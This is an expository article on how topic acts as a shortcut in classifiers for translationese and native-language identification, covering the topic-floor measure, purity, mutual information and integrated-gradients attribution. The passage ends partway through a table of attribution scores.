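# Topic shortcuts in neural text classifiers and how prompting and probing reveal them

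## Topic as a shortcut in weak-signal classification

Text classification is the task of giving each text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam. In supervised classification, people train a program on texts with known labels, adjusting it until its predictions match those labels. They then measure its accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on labeled texts kept out of training. With two equally common labels, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

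Some classifiers have to detect a faint property of the writing, such as whether a text is a translation or what its author's native language is. The property a classifier is supposed to detect is its intended signal. An intended signal is weak if it is faint in any one text and competes with stronger properties such as genre, author and topic. Topic covers what a text is about, including the places, people and institutions it names. When texts with different labels happen to differ in topic, a classifier can score well by recognising the topic. The usual test will not reveal this, because the test texts come from the same collection as the training texts.

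### How the classifiers work

In early work, researchers chose a classifier's features by hand. They counted function words (*the*, *of*, *whereas*) or part-of-speech sequences and passed the counts to a simple model such as a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers who wanted to keep topic out could leave content words off the feature list.

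Neural encoders removed that choice. An encoder such as BERT turns a text into long lists of numbers, called its internal representation. Google first trained BERT to fill in missing words in a large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. Anyone can then fine-tune it by continuing to train its weights on labelled examples of a particular task. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) describes this two-step process as the prevalent approach to language-understanding tasks.

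Learned features can give much higher accuracy than hand-made ones. In *Explaining Translationese*, Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell translated German paragraphs from original ones. A support vector machine with 108 hand-made features reached 73.2% accuracy, while a fine-tuned BERT reached 92.2%. When they gave the support vector machine the features BERT had learned, it reached 92.0%, so the gap comes almost entirely from the features. But nobody chose the learned features, and we can't directly read off what they measure.

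Prompting lets a language model perform a task without changing its weights. The user describes the task in words and may add a few labelled texts, called in-context examples. In *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, Zhang and Salle (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to identify the first language of essay writers without giving it any examples. It was right for 91.7% of the essays in a standard test set, a record at the time. Although prompting requires no training set for the task, the model can still rely on associations it learned in pretraining or on accidental patterns in the prompt's examples. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys such failures.

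### Two tasks with faint signals

Translationese refers to the systematic differences between translated texts and texts originally written in the same language. Some of these differences come from the influence of the source language. Others, such as simpler wording or a tendency to spell out what the original left implicit, may occur whatever the source language. Martin Gellerstam introduced the term in 1986. According to *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese* (Rabinovich and Wintner, 2016), he regarded the differences as a statistical phenomenon rather than a sign of poor translation.

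Statistical traces of translation are detectable only with enough text. Rabinovich and Wintner cut English originals and translations from French into chunks of about 2,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks). A classifier using only function words identified the translations with 96% to 98% accuracy when the training and test chunks came from the same corpus. The German paragraphs in the BERT experiment average 80 tokens, and a professional translation that short contains few such traces.

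Stronger differences between texts can also hide translationese. When Rabinovich and Wintner used function words to cluster a mix of chunks from different corpora, the algorithm separated the corpora perfectly but did not separate originals from translations. Classifiers that they trained on one corpus and tested on another, again with function words, reached only 56% to 64% accuracy. Topic cannot fully explain these results, because function words carry little information about topic and the corpora also differ in genre, period and register.

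Native language identification is the task of predicting an author's first language from text written in a second, usually English. It is used in research on language learning and in forensic linguistics. The evidence consists of spelling errors, sentence patterns and phrases that writers carry over word for word from their first language. TOEFL11, a common benchmark, holds 12,100 essays from an English test, 1,100 for each of eleven first languages, with an average length of 348 words. *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification* (2024) uses it alongside 770 essays from the ICLE corpus, written by highly proficient learners with seven first languages. More proficient writers leave fewer traces of their first language. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019), in *Topics to Avoid*, worked with both test essays and Reddit posts, and they consider the essays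 easier to classify because their writers are less proficient.

### How topic becomes tied to the label

Topic usually enters these corpora unintentionally, through the people who produced the texts. The 42,000 German paragraphs used by Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues come from the proceedings of the European Parliament. Half are German originals and half are translations from Spanish. Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* that the translations contain Spanish place names where the originals tend to have German ones, because speakers mention their own countries. Such names are also among the words with the highest attribution scores, which measure how much each word contributed to a classifier's prediction.

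Kumar and colleagues took English Reddit posts by native speakers of ten different languages, many of them from forums about Europe, and listed the words most overrepresented in each group. The Finnish list begins with *finland*, *finnish*, *finns* and *helsinki*, and later includes *sauna* and *nokia*. The Greek list includes *athens* and *syriza*, a political party. Hardly any of the listed words have to do with style, though *also*, on the German list, might. A classifier trained on such posts will treat a mention of Sweden as evidence that the author is Swedish.

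In both corpora, one fact about the author, roughly their country of origin, influences both the label and the topic. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) treats this as a general condition for spurious correlations, which require a factor that is informative about both the text's features and the label in the training data.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise because a data set samples the world unevenly. The Parliament corpus has both kinds. Spanish-speaking members do talk about Spain more than their German colleagues, but *Barcelona* is such a strong sign of translated text only because every translation in the experiment comes from Spanish. If the translations had come from twenty languages, the name would have identified only a small part of the translated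 half.

Essay corpora limit the problem because their writers answer set questions. The test essays that Kumar and colleagues used answer eight questions in all. Topic can still serve as a shortcut if speakers of one language answered some questions more often than speakers of other languages did, or if a question leads writers to talk about home.

### What makes a correlation spurious

Write Y for the label and A for some attribute of a text, such as "names a place in Spain". There is a spurious correlation between them when

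P(Y | A) ≠ P(Y), and A is no part of the task.

P(Y) is the probability of a label before the attribute A is known, and P(Y | A) is the probability once it is known. If half of all texts are translations, but nine in ten texts that name a Spanish place are translations, then naming a Spanish place is informative about the label. We can establish this by counting, but more data will not settle whether the attribute belongs to the task.

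Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that only knowledge of the subject can separate spurious features from legitimate ones. In a set of reviews by people who like pizza, for example, *pizza* and *amazing* both correlate with a positive verdict. Replacing *pizza* with *movie* in "the pizza was amazing" usually leaves the verdict unchanged, while many replacements for *amazing* would reverse it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, draw a similar line between features that are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, which a model should ignore, and features that are necessary but not sufficient for predicting it, such as the word *not*.

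This swap test needs care with translations, because editing a translated paragraph can't change the fact that it was translated. Replacing a translator's stilted phrase with a natural one leaves it a translation, and so does replacing *Barcelona* with *Stuttgart*. When the label shapes the text, as it does here, Eisenstein suggests asking instead whether the feature would change if the label did. If the member had given the same speech in German, it would still contain *Barcelona*, but it might not contain the verb form *sagte* ("said"). Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues suspect that translators choose this written past tense where a German speaker would say *hat gesagt*. By Eisenstein's test, the place name is spurious and the verb form belongs to the intended signal.

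Whether a cue is spurious also depends on the purpose of the classification. The running example in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* is photographs of waterbirds, which tend to have water in the background. The water is a spurious cue for sorting birds by their bodies but a relevant one for sorting them by habitat.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation, whether a model learned the rule in training or merely follows it when prompted. Researchers also call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that appeared to understand human language and solve simple intellectual tasks. Careful examination showed that Hans was responding to his questioners' involuntary facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see their faces. His audience had checked only whether his answers were correct, and they were. To discover what he was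 doing, someone had to remove the cue without changing the task.

### Predicting, encoding and using

Three claims are easy to confuse: that topic predicts the label, that a model encodes topic, and that a model uses topic. The first is about the data set. One can check it without any classifier of translations, by sorting the texts into topics automatically and measuring how well the topics line up with the labels. Borah and colleagues call the resulting accuracy the topic floor. The second claim is about the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A model encodes topic if a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes those numbers as input, can recover the topic from them. The third is about the model's decisions. A model uses topic if its decisions change when the topic changes and the intended signal stays the same.

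Borah and colleagues write that topics lining up with the label do not prove that BERT relies on them. They trained BERT to recognise automatically found topics, and it got 83% right with two topics and 57% with 207, well above the accuracy of always choosing the largest topic. BERT can therefore learn such topics when trained to recognise them. This does not establish that it uses them when trained to spot translations, though Borah and colleagues think it prudent to assume so.

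Finding that a classifier encodes a feature does not show that it uses that feature. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) distinguishes learning to extract a linguistic feature from acquiring a bias towards using it. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. A probe can recover who does what to whom in a sentence from BERT's representations with more than 90% accuracy. Yet a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another will accept that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer", because all the words match. Likewise, a probe may find topic in a translation classifier that does not use topic to make its decisions. Only the reverse inference is secure, because a model that uses topic must encode it somehow.

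### Why training rewards topic

An invented example shows why a classifier might rely on topic. Half of a set of German texts are translations from Spanish. A Spanish place name occurs in 30% of the translations and 3% of the originals, while a stylistic cue, perhaps a verb form, occurs in 55% of the translations and 45% of the originals. A cue's weight as evidence is its log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how many times more often it occurs under one label than under the other. The weights of independent cues add up.

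| Cue | Translated | Original | Weight if present | Weight if absent | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish place name | 30% | 3% | +2.30 | −0.33 | 63.5% |
| Stylistic cue | 55% | 45% | +0.20 | −0.20 | 55% |

The place name has a log-likelihood ratio of ln(0.30/0.03) ≈ 2.30 and the stylistic cue ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20, so one place name outweighs eleven independent stylistic cues. The rule "translated if it names a Spanish place, otherwise original" correctly classifies 30% of translations and 97% of originals, an average of 63.5%. The stylistic rule correctly classifies 55% of each, and a majority vote of eleven such cues reaches 63.3%, slightly below the place-name rule.

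Adding a single stylistic cue to the place name does not improve accuracy. In a text without a place name, the evidence favours "original" by 0.33, and a cue worth 0.20 is too weak to reverse that, so the combined rule classifies every text as the place name alone would. Training reduces error wherever it is easiest to do so, and style helps little until many small cues are combined.

Now suppose the new originals include German speeches about Spain, so that place names are equally common in both classes. The place-name rule's accuracy falls to 50%, however common the names are, while the stylistic rule's stays at 55%. Even when the place-name rule was 63.5% accurate, it misclassified every original that mentions a Spanish place and every translation that doesn't.

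Real cues are neither independent nor equally strong, and a long text contains many more stylistic cues than an invented example with one. This is presumably why function words did so well on chunks of 2,000 tokens. But a test set from the same source repeats the correlation between topic and label, so it hides a model's reliance on topic. Du and colleagues state the usual assumption as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), meaning that texts X and labels Y have the same joint distribution in training and test data. They report that a BERT model can lose more than 20% of its accuracy on language-understanding tasks when this assumption fails.

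### What theory adds

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view of such correlations. They argue that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label. For every word x, the probability p(y | x) should be the same for all labels y. Even a correlation between *amazing* and positive film reviews is suspect, because a competent reader knows that the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence.

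They also model how biased collection produces such correlations. A collector draws texts from an unbiased pool. If a text contains word x and has the disfavoured label, the collector returns it to the pool with probability r and draws again. Among the collected texts that contain x, the expected share with the favoured label is then 1/(2 − r), which is one half when r is 0 and approaches 1 as r does. The place name in the invented example, with ten translations for every original, corresponds to r = 0.9. Collecting more texts in the same way leaves the expected share unchanged and reduces the random variation around it, so a larger corpus only makes the correlation clearer.

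Gardner and colleagues' point about data collection also applies to weak-signal tasks, but their strict definition, under which no single feature may be informative, does not. Translationese consists of small differences in how often words and constructions occur, so making every single feature uninformative would remove the intended signal along with the topic. Gardner and colleagues confine their claim to language understanding, so this limits how far the claim extends more than it refutes it. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) similarly argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that, for language tasks in general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document leaves nothing to learn.

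A model's preference for one informative feature over another depends on more than the data. Lovering and colleagues proposed two factors: how easily the model can extract each feature after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data offer against the spurious one. They measured ease of extraction in bits, with fewer bits for features that a probe learns quickly. They measured evidence as the share of training examples that contain the spurious feature but not the target feature, which determines the label.

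Lovering and colleagues' toy task used sequences of ten numbers, in which the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, which is just as easy to spot, the network made no errors once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the training data. When the target was that the first and last numbers match, which took about a thousand times as many bits to extract as the 2, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large part of the data contradicted it. The pattern held for pretrained models on twenty sets of English sentences. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the less counterevidence a model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. The researchers note that they have not shown this relationship to be causal.

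They did not test topic either. But a place name is a single word and among the easiest features of a text to pick up, while the influence of Spanish syntax on a German paragraph is spread over many words. A classifier would probably rely on topic even if topic and syntax predicted the label equally well.

Studies outside text classification report similar results. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data and simple images in which they could vary a feature's predictiveness separately from how easy it was to extract. Nonlinear networks sometimes chose the easier feature over the more predictive one, and linear models were much less prone to do so. The two factors may be hard to separate in practice, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that shortcuts were easier to learn when they correlated more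 strongly with the true label. Prompted models also favor some features over others. When the in-context examples could be explained by either sentiment or length, the GPT-3 models in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) generally relied on sentiment.

### When topic is legitimate evidence

Reliance on topic is not always a fault. If an anonymous English post mentions Helsinki three times, a forensic linguist has a reason to suspect a Finnish author and should take that evidence into account. Gardner and colleagues grant that exploiting such cues is useful if the goal is simply an accurate system. When the shortcut and the proper feature are correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier relies on the shortcut to some degree, so Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that level as bias. Schwartz and Stanovsky go further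 and argue that default expectations of this kind are central to understanding language.

The objection holds as long as the texts being classified show the same correlation as the training texts. Someone sorting more speeches from the same Parliament, in the same pair of languages, loses nothing by letting the classifier use place names. But a scholar who wants to know how translated German differs from other German learns nothing from a classifier that detects mentions of Spain. There is also no reason to expect translated novels or newspaper articles to mention Spain more often than originals do.

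In forensic work, topic is real evidence, but it is also the easiest thing for a writer to fake, and the investigator can see it without a classifier. If an investigator has already noted the mentions of Helsinki and then adds the output of a classifier that relies on those mentions, they count the same evidence twice.

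## Measuring how well topic predicts the label

How much a classifier could gain from topic depends on how strongly topic and label are correlated in the texts. If we already know which words give away the label, as with Spanish place names, we can count them. Borah and colleagues designed the topic floor for the harder case, where nobody knows in advance what topics the texts cover.

They calculated it for the 42,000 Parliament paragraphs, half of which are German originals (O) and half translations from Spanish (T). The corpus contains only speeches from before 2004, because it may be unclear whether translators of later speeches worked from the speaker's own words or from an earlier translation. Both halves come from the same institution and genre, so genre differences cannot explain why a topic appears more often in one half than in the other.

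### Sorting paragraphs into topics

A topic model is a program that finds recurring subjects in a collection of texts without using labels. Borah and colleagues mainly used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard choice. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced the method, which treats each text as a mixture of topics. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. For example, a fisheries topic would give high probabilities to *quota* and *vessel*.

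*Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* (2021) sets out, step by step, the simplified account of how texts are produced that LDA relies on. Each text is first assigned a randomly drawn set of topic proportions, such as 70% fisheries and 30% budget. Each word is then produced by drawing a topic according to those proportions and drawing a word from that topic's list. The program works backwards, using only the words to search for topics and proportions that would make the observed texts probable. The user has to fix the number of topics in advance, and Borah and colleagues tried eleven settings between 2 and 500.

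They also used BERTopic (Grootendorst, 2022), which is built from separate parts. An encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A second program shortens these lists, and a third finds dense clusters and leaves stray texts unassigned as outliers. Each cluster counts as a topic, which BERTopic then describes using words that are frequent in that cluster and rarer elsewhere. The clustering determines the number of topics, which was 207 for the Parliament paragraphs. One topic was about Turkey, another about Israel and the Palestinians, and a third about Cuba.

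LDA gives every paragraph a proportion for each topic, and these proportions can also serve as a training target for models meant to ignore topic. For their measure, Borah and colleagues assigned each paragraph only its most probable topic. Grootendorst lists the assumption of one topic per text as a weakness of BERTopic, since a real document may have several. The assumption is more plausible for single paragraphs than for whole speeches.

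### From topics to a score

Suppose that topic i contains Oᵢ originals and Tᵢ translations, nᵢ = Oᵢ + Tᵢ paragraphs in all. Its alignment with the labels is the share of the more common label:

align(i) = max(Oᵢ, Tᵢ) / nᵢ

This is 1 if the topic contains only originals or only translations, and 0.5 if it contains equal numbers of both. Taking the maximum makes the direction of the lean irrelevant. To score the whole set of topics, Borah and colleagues average the alignments, weighting each topic by its share of the N paragraphs in the data:

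average alignment = Σ (nᵢ / N) × max(Oᵢ, Tᵢ) / nᵢ = (1 / N) Σ max(Oᵢ, Tᵢ)

The nᵢ cancel, leaving the formula for purity, a long-established measure of how well a clustering matches known classes. Stanford NLP's textbook page *Evaluation of clustering* describes purity as the accuracy you get by assigning every cluster to its most frequent class.

An invented collection of 500 originals and 500 translations shows the calculation.

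| Topic | Originals | Translations | Total | Alignment | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 120 | 400 | 0.70 | 280 |
| B | 105 | 245 | 350 | 0.70 | 245 |
| C | 115 | 135 | 250 | 0.54 | 135 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.66 | 660 |

Someone who sees only the topic of each paragraph does best by guessing "original" for topic A and "translated" for B and C. They will be right 660 times out of 1,000, so the purity is 0.66. Nearly all the gain over guessing without the topic comes from A and B.

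### The proposed topic floor

On the Parliament paragraphs, average alignment ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 depending on the topic model. LDA's highest scores, 0.611 to 0.618, came with 10, 20 or 30 topics, and BERTopic reached 0.62 with 207 topics. Someone who knew only a paragraph's main topic could therefore tell originals from translations about 62% of the time.

When Borah and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognise such topics, its accuracy varied with the topic model and the number of topics.

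| Topic model | Number of topics | BERT's accuracy | Share of the largest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 2 | 83% | 50% |
| LDA | 10 | 64% | 18% |
| LDA | 20 | 42% | 13% |
| LDA | 30 | 44% | 11% |
| BERTopic | 207 | 57% | given as 0.2% |

The comparison with always predicting the largest topic is less certain for BERTopic than for LDA, because the baseline of 0.2% must be a mistake. The largest of 207 topics must hold at least 1/207 of the paragraphs, or about 0.5%, and could hold far more if the outliers counted as a topic. BERTopic also builds its clusters from the output of an encoder related to BERT, which may be why its 207 topics were easier for BERT to predict than LDA's 20.

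Borah and colleagues conclude that chance (0.5) is the wrong baseline for these data and recommend using a topic floor of 0.62 instead. The idea comes from electronics, where the noise floor is the level of background noise below which a signal cannot be detected. A classifier that scores 0.60 on these paragraphs would beat chance, but that score would not show that it had detected translation.

Most of the neural classifiers trained on these data reach 0.9 or more, well above the new baseline of 0.62. The difference of about 0.3 could be credited to translationese only if 0.62 were the most that any classifier could get from topic.

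A score below the floor also does not show that a classifier relies on topic. *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026) reports F1 scores of around 60% on short segments and 74% to 84% on whole documents for classifiers built on hand-made linguistic features. (F1 combines two kinds of error into one number, and guessing would give about 50% here.) The researchers chose such features partly because Borah and colleagues had shown that classifiers using embeddings might exploit signals unrelated to translation. The segment scores are close to 0.62, but that figure comes from a different data set, and features such as syntactic complexity carry little information about topic. The segment scores are more likely low because short segments contain little evidence of translation.

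### Why 0.62 is not an upper bound

Borah and colleagues describe 0.62 as an upper bound on how well topic can predict the label in their data, because some of the topics may reflect genuine traces of translation. If they do, topic itself contributes less. LDA works with words, and certain verb forms, for instance, may be typical of both a topic and translators. BERTopic has a similar weakness, since an embedding represents the whole paragraph and may capture some of its style along with its subject.

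The figure of 0.62 might be too high for this reason, but it could also be too low, because a single label per paragraph discards most of what the paragraph is about. Suppose that topic C in the invented example is fisheries. Of its 250 paragraphs, 120 mention the North Sea (95 originals and 25 translations) and the other 130 Galicia (20 originals and 110 translations). As one topic, C is almost useless for telling the classes apart. Splitting it into these two groups raises the number of correct guesses from 135 to 205 and the purity of the whole collection from 0.66 to 0.73. A classifier that reads the words can make this distinction even if the topic model doesn't.

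Splitting topics further can never reduce purity, because the majority counts of the parts add up to at least the majority count of the whole. Purity computed from coarse topic labels is therefore closer to a lower bound on how well all the topical words together could predict the label. The Parliament data suggest that the underestimate may be considerable. Borah and colleagues found little sign of geographic topics in LDA's output, although Spanish and German place names are the one topical giveaway researchers had already identified in these paragraphs. A speech about fisheries, transport or regional funds can mention *Barcelona*, but the label for its main subject will not reflect that. Borah and colleagues also masked the names in the same paragraphs, which tests that giveaway more directly.

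### How much purity arises by chance

Purity also has a bias in the opposite direction. If every paragraph were its own topic, each topic would be perfectly pure and the score would be 1, even if topic and label were unrelated. Any set of small topics inflates the score in the same way, but to a lesser degree.

The size of the effect follows from coin tossing. If topic has nothing to do with the label, the number of originals in a topic of n paragraphs behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. It will rarely be exactly n/2, and purity counts any surplus, on either side, as alignment. For n tosses with probability p of heads and q = 1 − p of tails, the average distance from the expected number is approximately √(2npq/π), a classical result that Elezović (2026), in *Local binomial expansions with an Appell shift, and the mean absolute deviation*, refines. With p = q = 1/2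 this is √(n/2π). Dividing by n gives the average excess of alignment over 0.5:

excess ≈ 1 / √(2πn)

The excess is 0.13 for a topic of 10 paragraphs and 0.03 for BERTopic's 207 topics, which contain 203 paragraphs on average. It would be 0.006 with ten LDA topics of 4,200 paragraphs each and 0.04 with 500 topics of 84 paragraphs each. These figures assume topics of equal size. For a given number of topics, unequal sizes make the overall excess smaller.

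LDA's score of about 0.62 is therefore stronger evidence than BERTopic's similar score. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that purity permits fair comparisons only between clusterings with the same number of clusters. Chance contributes almost nothing to LDA's score with 10 to 30 topics, but it may account for up to 0.03 of BERTopic's. The correction for BERTopic is probably smaller than 0.03, because chance inflates purity most when a topic is truly balanced between originals and translations. If the underlying rate of translations in a topic of 203 paragraphs is 62%, originals will almost never outnumber translations by chance, so there is hardly any inflation to correct.

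Chance cannot explain why LDA's purity peaked at 10 to 30 topics, because chance alone would produce higher scores with 100 or 500 topics. Purity can fall as the number of topics grows because LDA is fitted afresh, so the 500 topics are not subdivisions of the earlier ten. But the lowest observed purity, 0.55, is close to the 0.54 that 500 equal-sized topics would produce with no real alignment between topic and label.

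The coin-tossing calculation wrongly treats paragraphs as independent. Paragraphs from the same speech share a label and probably a topic, so they behave more like one toss than several. If each speech contributed four paragraphs to a topic, the excess for BERTopic would double to about 0.06.

One could estimate the chance level by shuffling. De Vries, Geva and Trotman (2012), in *Document Clustering Evaluation*, randomly reassign the documents to clusters of the same sizes as the real ones, compute the same score, and subtract it from the real score. They applied this to clusterings of 146,225 Wikipedia articles from a research competition. One entry, with a few large clusters and many small ones, had scored very well on a measure of how tightly relevant documents were grouped, but after the subtraction it did no better than random. For the Parliament data, it would make sense to shuffle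 whole speeches so that paragraphs from the same speech stay together. However, subtraction removes the full chance excess even from topics that really do lean toward one label, so the corrected score tends to be too low.

### A topic-only classifier tested on new texts

A supervised classifier trained only on topical features would give a better estimate. Its features could include the full LDA proportions, instead of just the most probable topic, and the names and content nouns in each paragraph. The researchers would train it on some of the speeches to separate originals from translations, then measure its accuracy on the others.

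Testing on new speeches guards against chance, because an accidental link between topic and label in the training speeches will not help predict the labels of new ones. In the invented example, topic C has 135 translations and 115 originals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Purity counts all 135 translations as correct, while a test on new paragraphs would show whether topic C really contains more translations. To keep training material out of the test, the researchers should assign each whole speech to either the training set or the test set, and fit the topic model on the training speeches only.

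The classifier would also recover much of the information that a single topic label discards, since it could combine *Galicia* with fisheries. Its accuracy would not be an upper bound, because a better classifier might predict the label more accurately from the same features. Someone also has to decide which features count as topical. Place names are a safe choice, but nouns are less so, because translators may prefer certain ones. Running the classifier once with names alone and once with nouns and topic proportions added would show how much its accuracy depends on that decision.

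Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news articles. A classifier that saw only each article's subject field achieved an F1 score of 1.000 on held-out articles, because the two classes use entirely different subject names. But the names are a poor guide to topic. The subject *politicsNews* appears only on real articles and *politics* only on fake ones, though the two presumably cover much the same topics. The score therefore reflects where the articles came from more than what they are about. A topic model fitted to both classes together would avoid this problem. Removing the subject field, the news agency's name and duplicate articles lowered a text classifier's F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, so a field can predict the label perfectly and still add little information beyond the rest of the text. Verma recommends that future studies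 of the collection report such metadata-only baselines.

For a prompted model, the baseline can be a second prompt that gives only the topic. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tests whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 can name who wrote a scientific paper. The model could do this by naming people who work on the subject, without recognising anyone's writing. So the researchers also gave it only the topic of each of 34 recent computational linguistics papers and asked for one junior and one senior researcher in that area. At least one of the two names was an author of the paper in 12% of cases when the prompt gave five keywords, and in 53% when it gave the title and abstract. Accuracy was higher with the full text than with either.

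The 12% is only four papers, and an abstract contains some of its authors' style as well as their topic. The comparison also changes the question from who works on a subject to who wrote a text. Still, this baseline captures the associations a prompted model brings from pretraining, which may help it even when the collection is perfectly balanced. Purity misses these because it depends only on how topics and labels are distributed in one collection.

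### Measures based on information

Purity can also be high simply because one class is large. Tiffeau-Mayer (2026), in *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off*, shows that it can never fall below the share of the largest class. If 90% of a collection of comments are harmless, any set of topics, even a random one, will have a purity of at least 0.90. Tiffeau-Mayer therefore rescales purity to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting the largest class's share and dividing by one minus that share. On this scale the Parliament result is (0.62 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.24, and the invented example scores 0.32.

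An alternative is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing a text's topic reduces uncertainty about its label. Purity registers only which label is in the majority, while mutual information takes account of the whole distribution. It counts a topic that shifts the odds from 90:10 to 60:40 as informative even though the best guess stays the same. To make values comparable across data sets, researchers usually divide by the average uncertainty of the two variables, which gives normalised mutual information:

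NMI = 2 I(topic; label) / (H(topic) + H(label))

I is the mutual information and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if topic and label are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Splitting topics into ever smaller ones can raise both purity and plain mutual information. Dividing by the entropies counteracts this, because splitting also raises the entropy of the topics.

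Small NMI values can be misleading, however. In the invented example, the NMI is only 0.07, but topic alone raises accuracy from 50% to 66%. *Organize the Web* (2025) reports an NMI of about 0.10 between the topic of web pages and their format, such as tutorial or news article, and describes this as close to zero. Treating the two as nearly independent may be good enough for a study of how to mix training data, but anyone looking for shortcuts should report accuracy as well as NMI.

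*Provenance, Not Behaviour* (2026), an audit of a data set for detecting attacks on computer networks, uses several measures so that its conclusions don't depend on any single one. For each column, the researchers calculate the share of rows whose value occurs under only one label, the held-out accuracy of a decision tree trained on that column alone, and the NMI between column and label. The same audit would work for texts with topic as a column, and a large gap between purity and held-out accuracy would reveal the effect of small topics.

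None of these statistics can distinguish a spurious association from a legitimate one, as Eisenstein's argument would predict. *FiLoRA* (2026), which presents a method for controlling the features a fine-tuned model relies on, ranks groups of features by their mutual information with the label. Across its data sets, many of the top-ranked groups are mainly spurious.

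## Attribution and masking as tests of what a classifier uses

Purity and similar measures describe only the texts, so researchers have to examine a trained classifier itself to learn what it relies on. They can score each word's contribution to a prediction (attribution), or mask some words and see how much accuracy falls.

### Where BERT's advantage comes from

Fine-tuned BERT's 19-point lead over the support vector machine on the German Parliament paragraphs comes from the features it learned. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues swapped the two models' features in both directions, and giving BERT the hand-made features removed its advantage.

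| Features | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | Support vector machine | 73.2% |
| Hand-made | BERT's final layer alone | 72.0% |
| Hand-made | Full BERT network, trained from scratch | 72.8% |
| Learned by BERT | Support vector machine | 92.0% |
| Learned by BERT | Fine-tuned BERT | 92.2% |

The number of features makes no difference. BERT summarises each paragraph in 768 numbers. When the researchers compressed these to 108 to match the size of the hand-made feature set, the support vector machine still reached 92.0%. Pretraining contributes only about three points, since a BERT trained from scratch on the same paragraphs reached 89.3%.

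The researchers also trained a BERT model to predict the 108 hand-made features from the text. A support vector machine that used this model's output reached 74.9%, about the same as with the features themselves. When they trained the whole network to recognise translations, it reached 89.3%, no better than a network that started from scratch. They take this as a sign that BERT learns the information in the hand-made features anyway, although the network may instead discard that information during the later training.

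The learned features might be better at detecting translation. But they might also capture topic, which the hand-made features, such as part-of-speech counts and word-sequence frequencies, mostly leave out.

### Integrated gradients

Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues used integrated gradients to see which words the networks relied on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced this attribution method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A network like BERT first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient measures how quickly the output changes as one of these numbers changes.

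Gradients alone can miss important inputs because they measure only the effect of tiny changes to the actual text. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though it is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

Integrated gradients avoids this by comparing the input x with a baseline input x′ that is supposed to contain no information. The score for the i-th number in the input is

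IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the network's output, such as the probability that a paragraph is a translation. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the method multiplies it by the distance the i-th number moves. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1.

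In practice, a program averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. The scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, so one can check whether enough points were used. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues averaged the scores across each token's embedding dimensions to get one score per token.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the baseline as an uninformative reference input with a near-zero score, such as a black image. Text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings, while Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues used the embedding of the padding token, which fills short texts out to a standard length. A translation classifier has no label for "no evidence", so it may favour "original" or "translated" even when the input is only padding. The attribution scores explain only how the real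 paragraph moves the output from that starting point.

### Place names and past-tense verbs

Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues averaged each token's scores over the test set and listed the twenty highest for each label. These are some of the entries for the pretrained BERT:

| Token | Points towards | Average score | Likely explanation |
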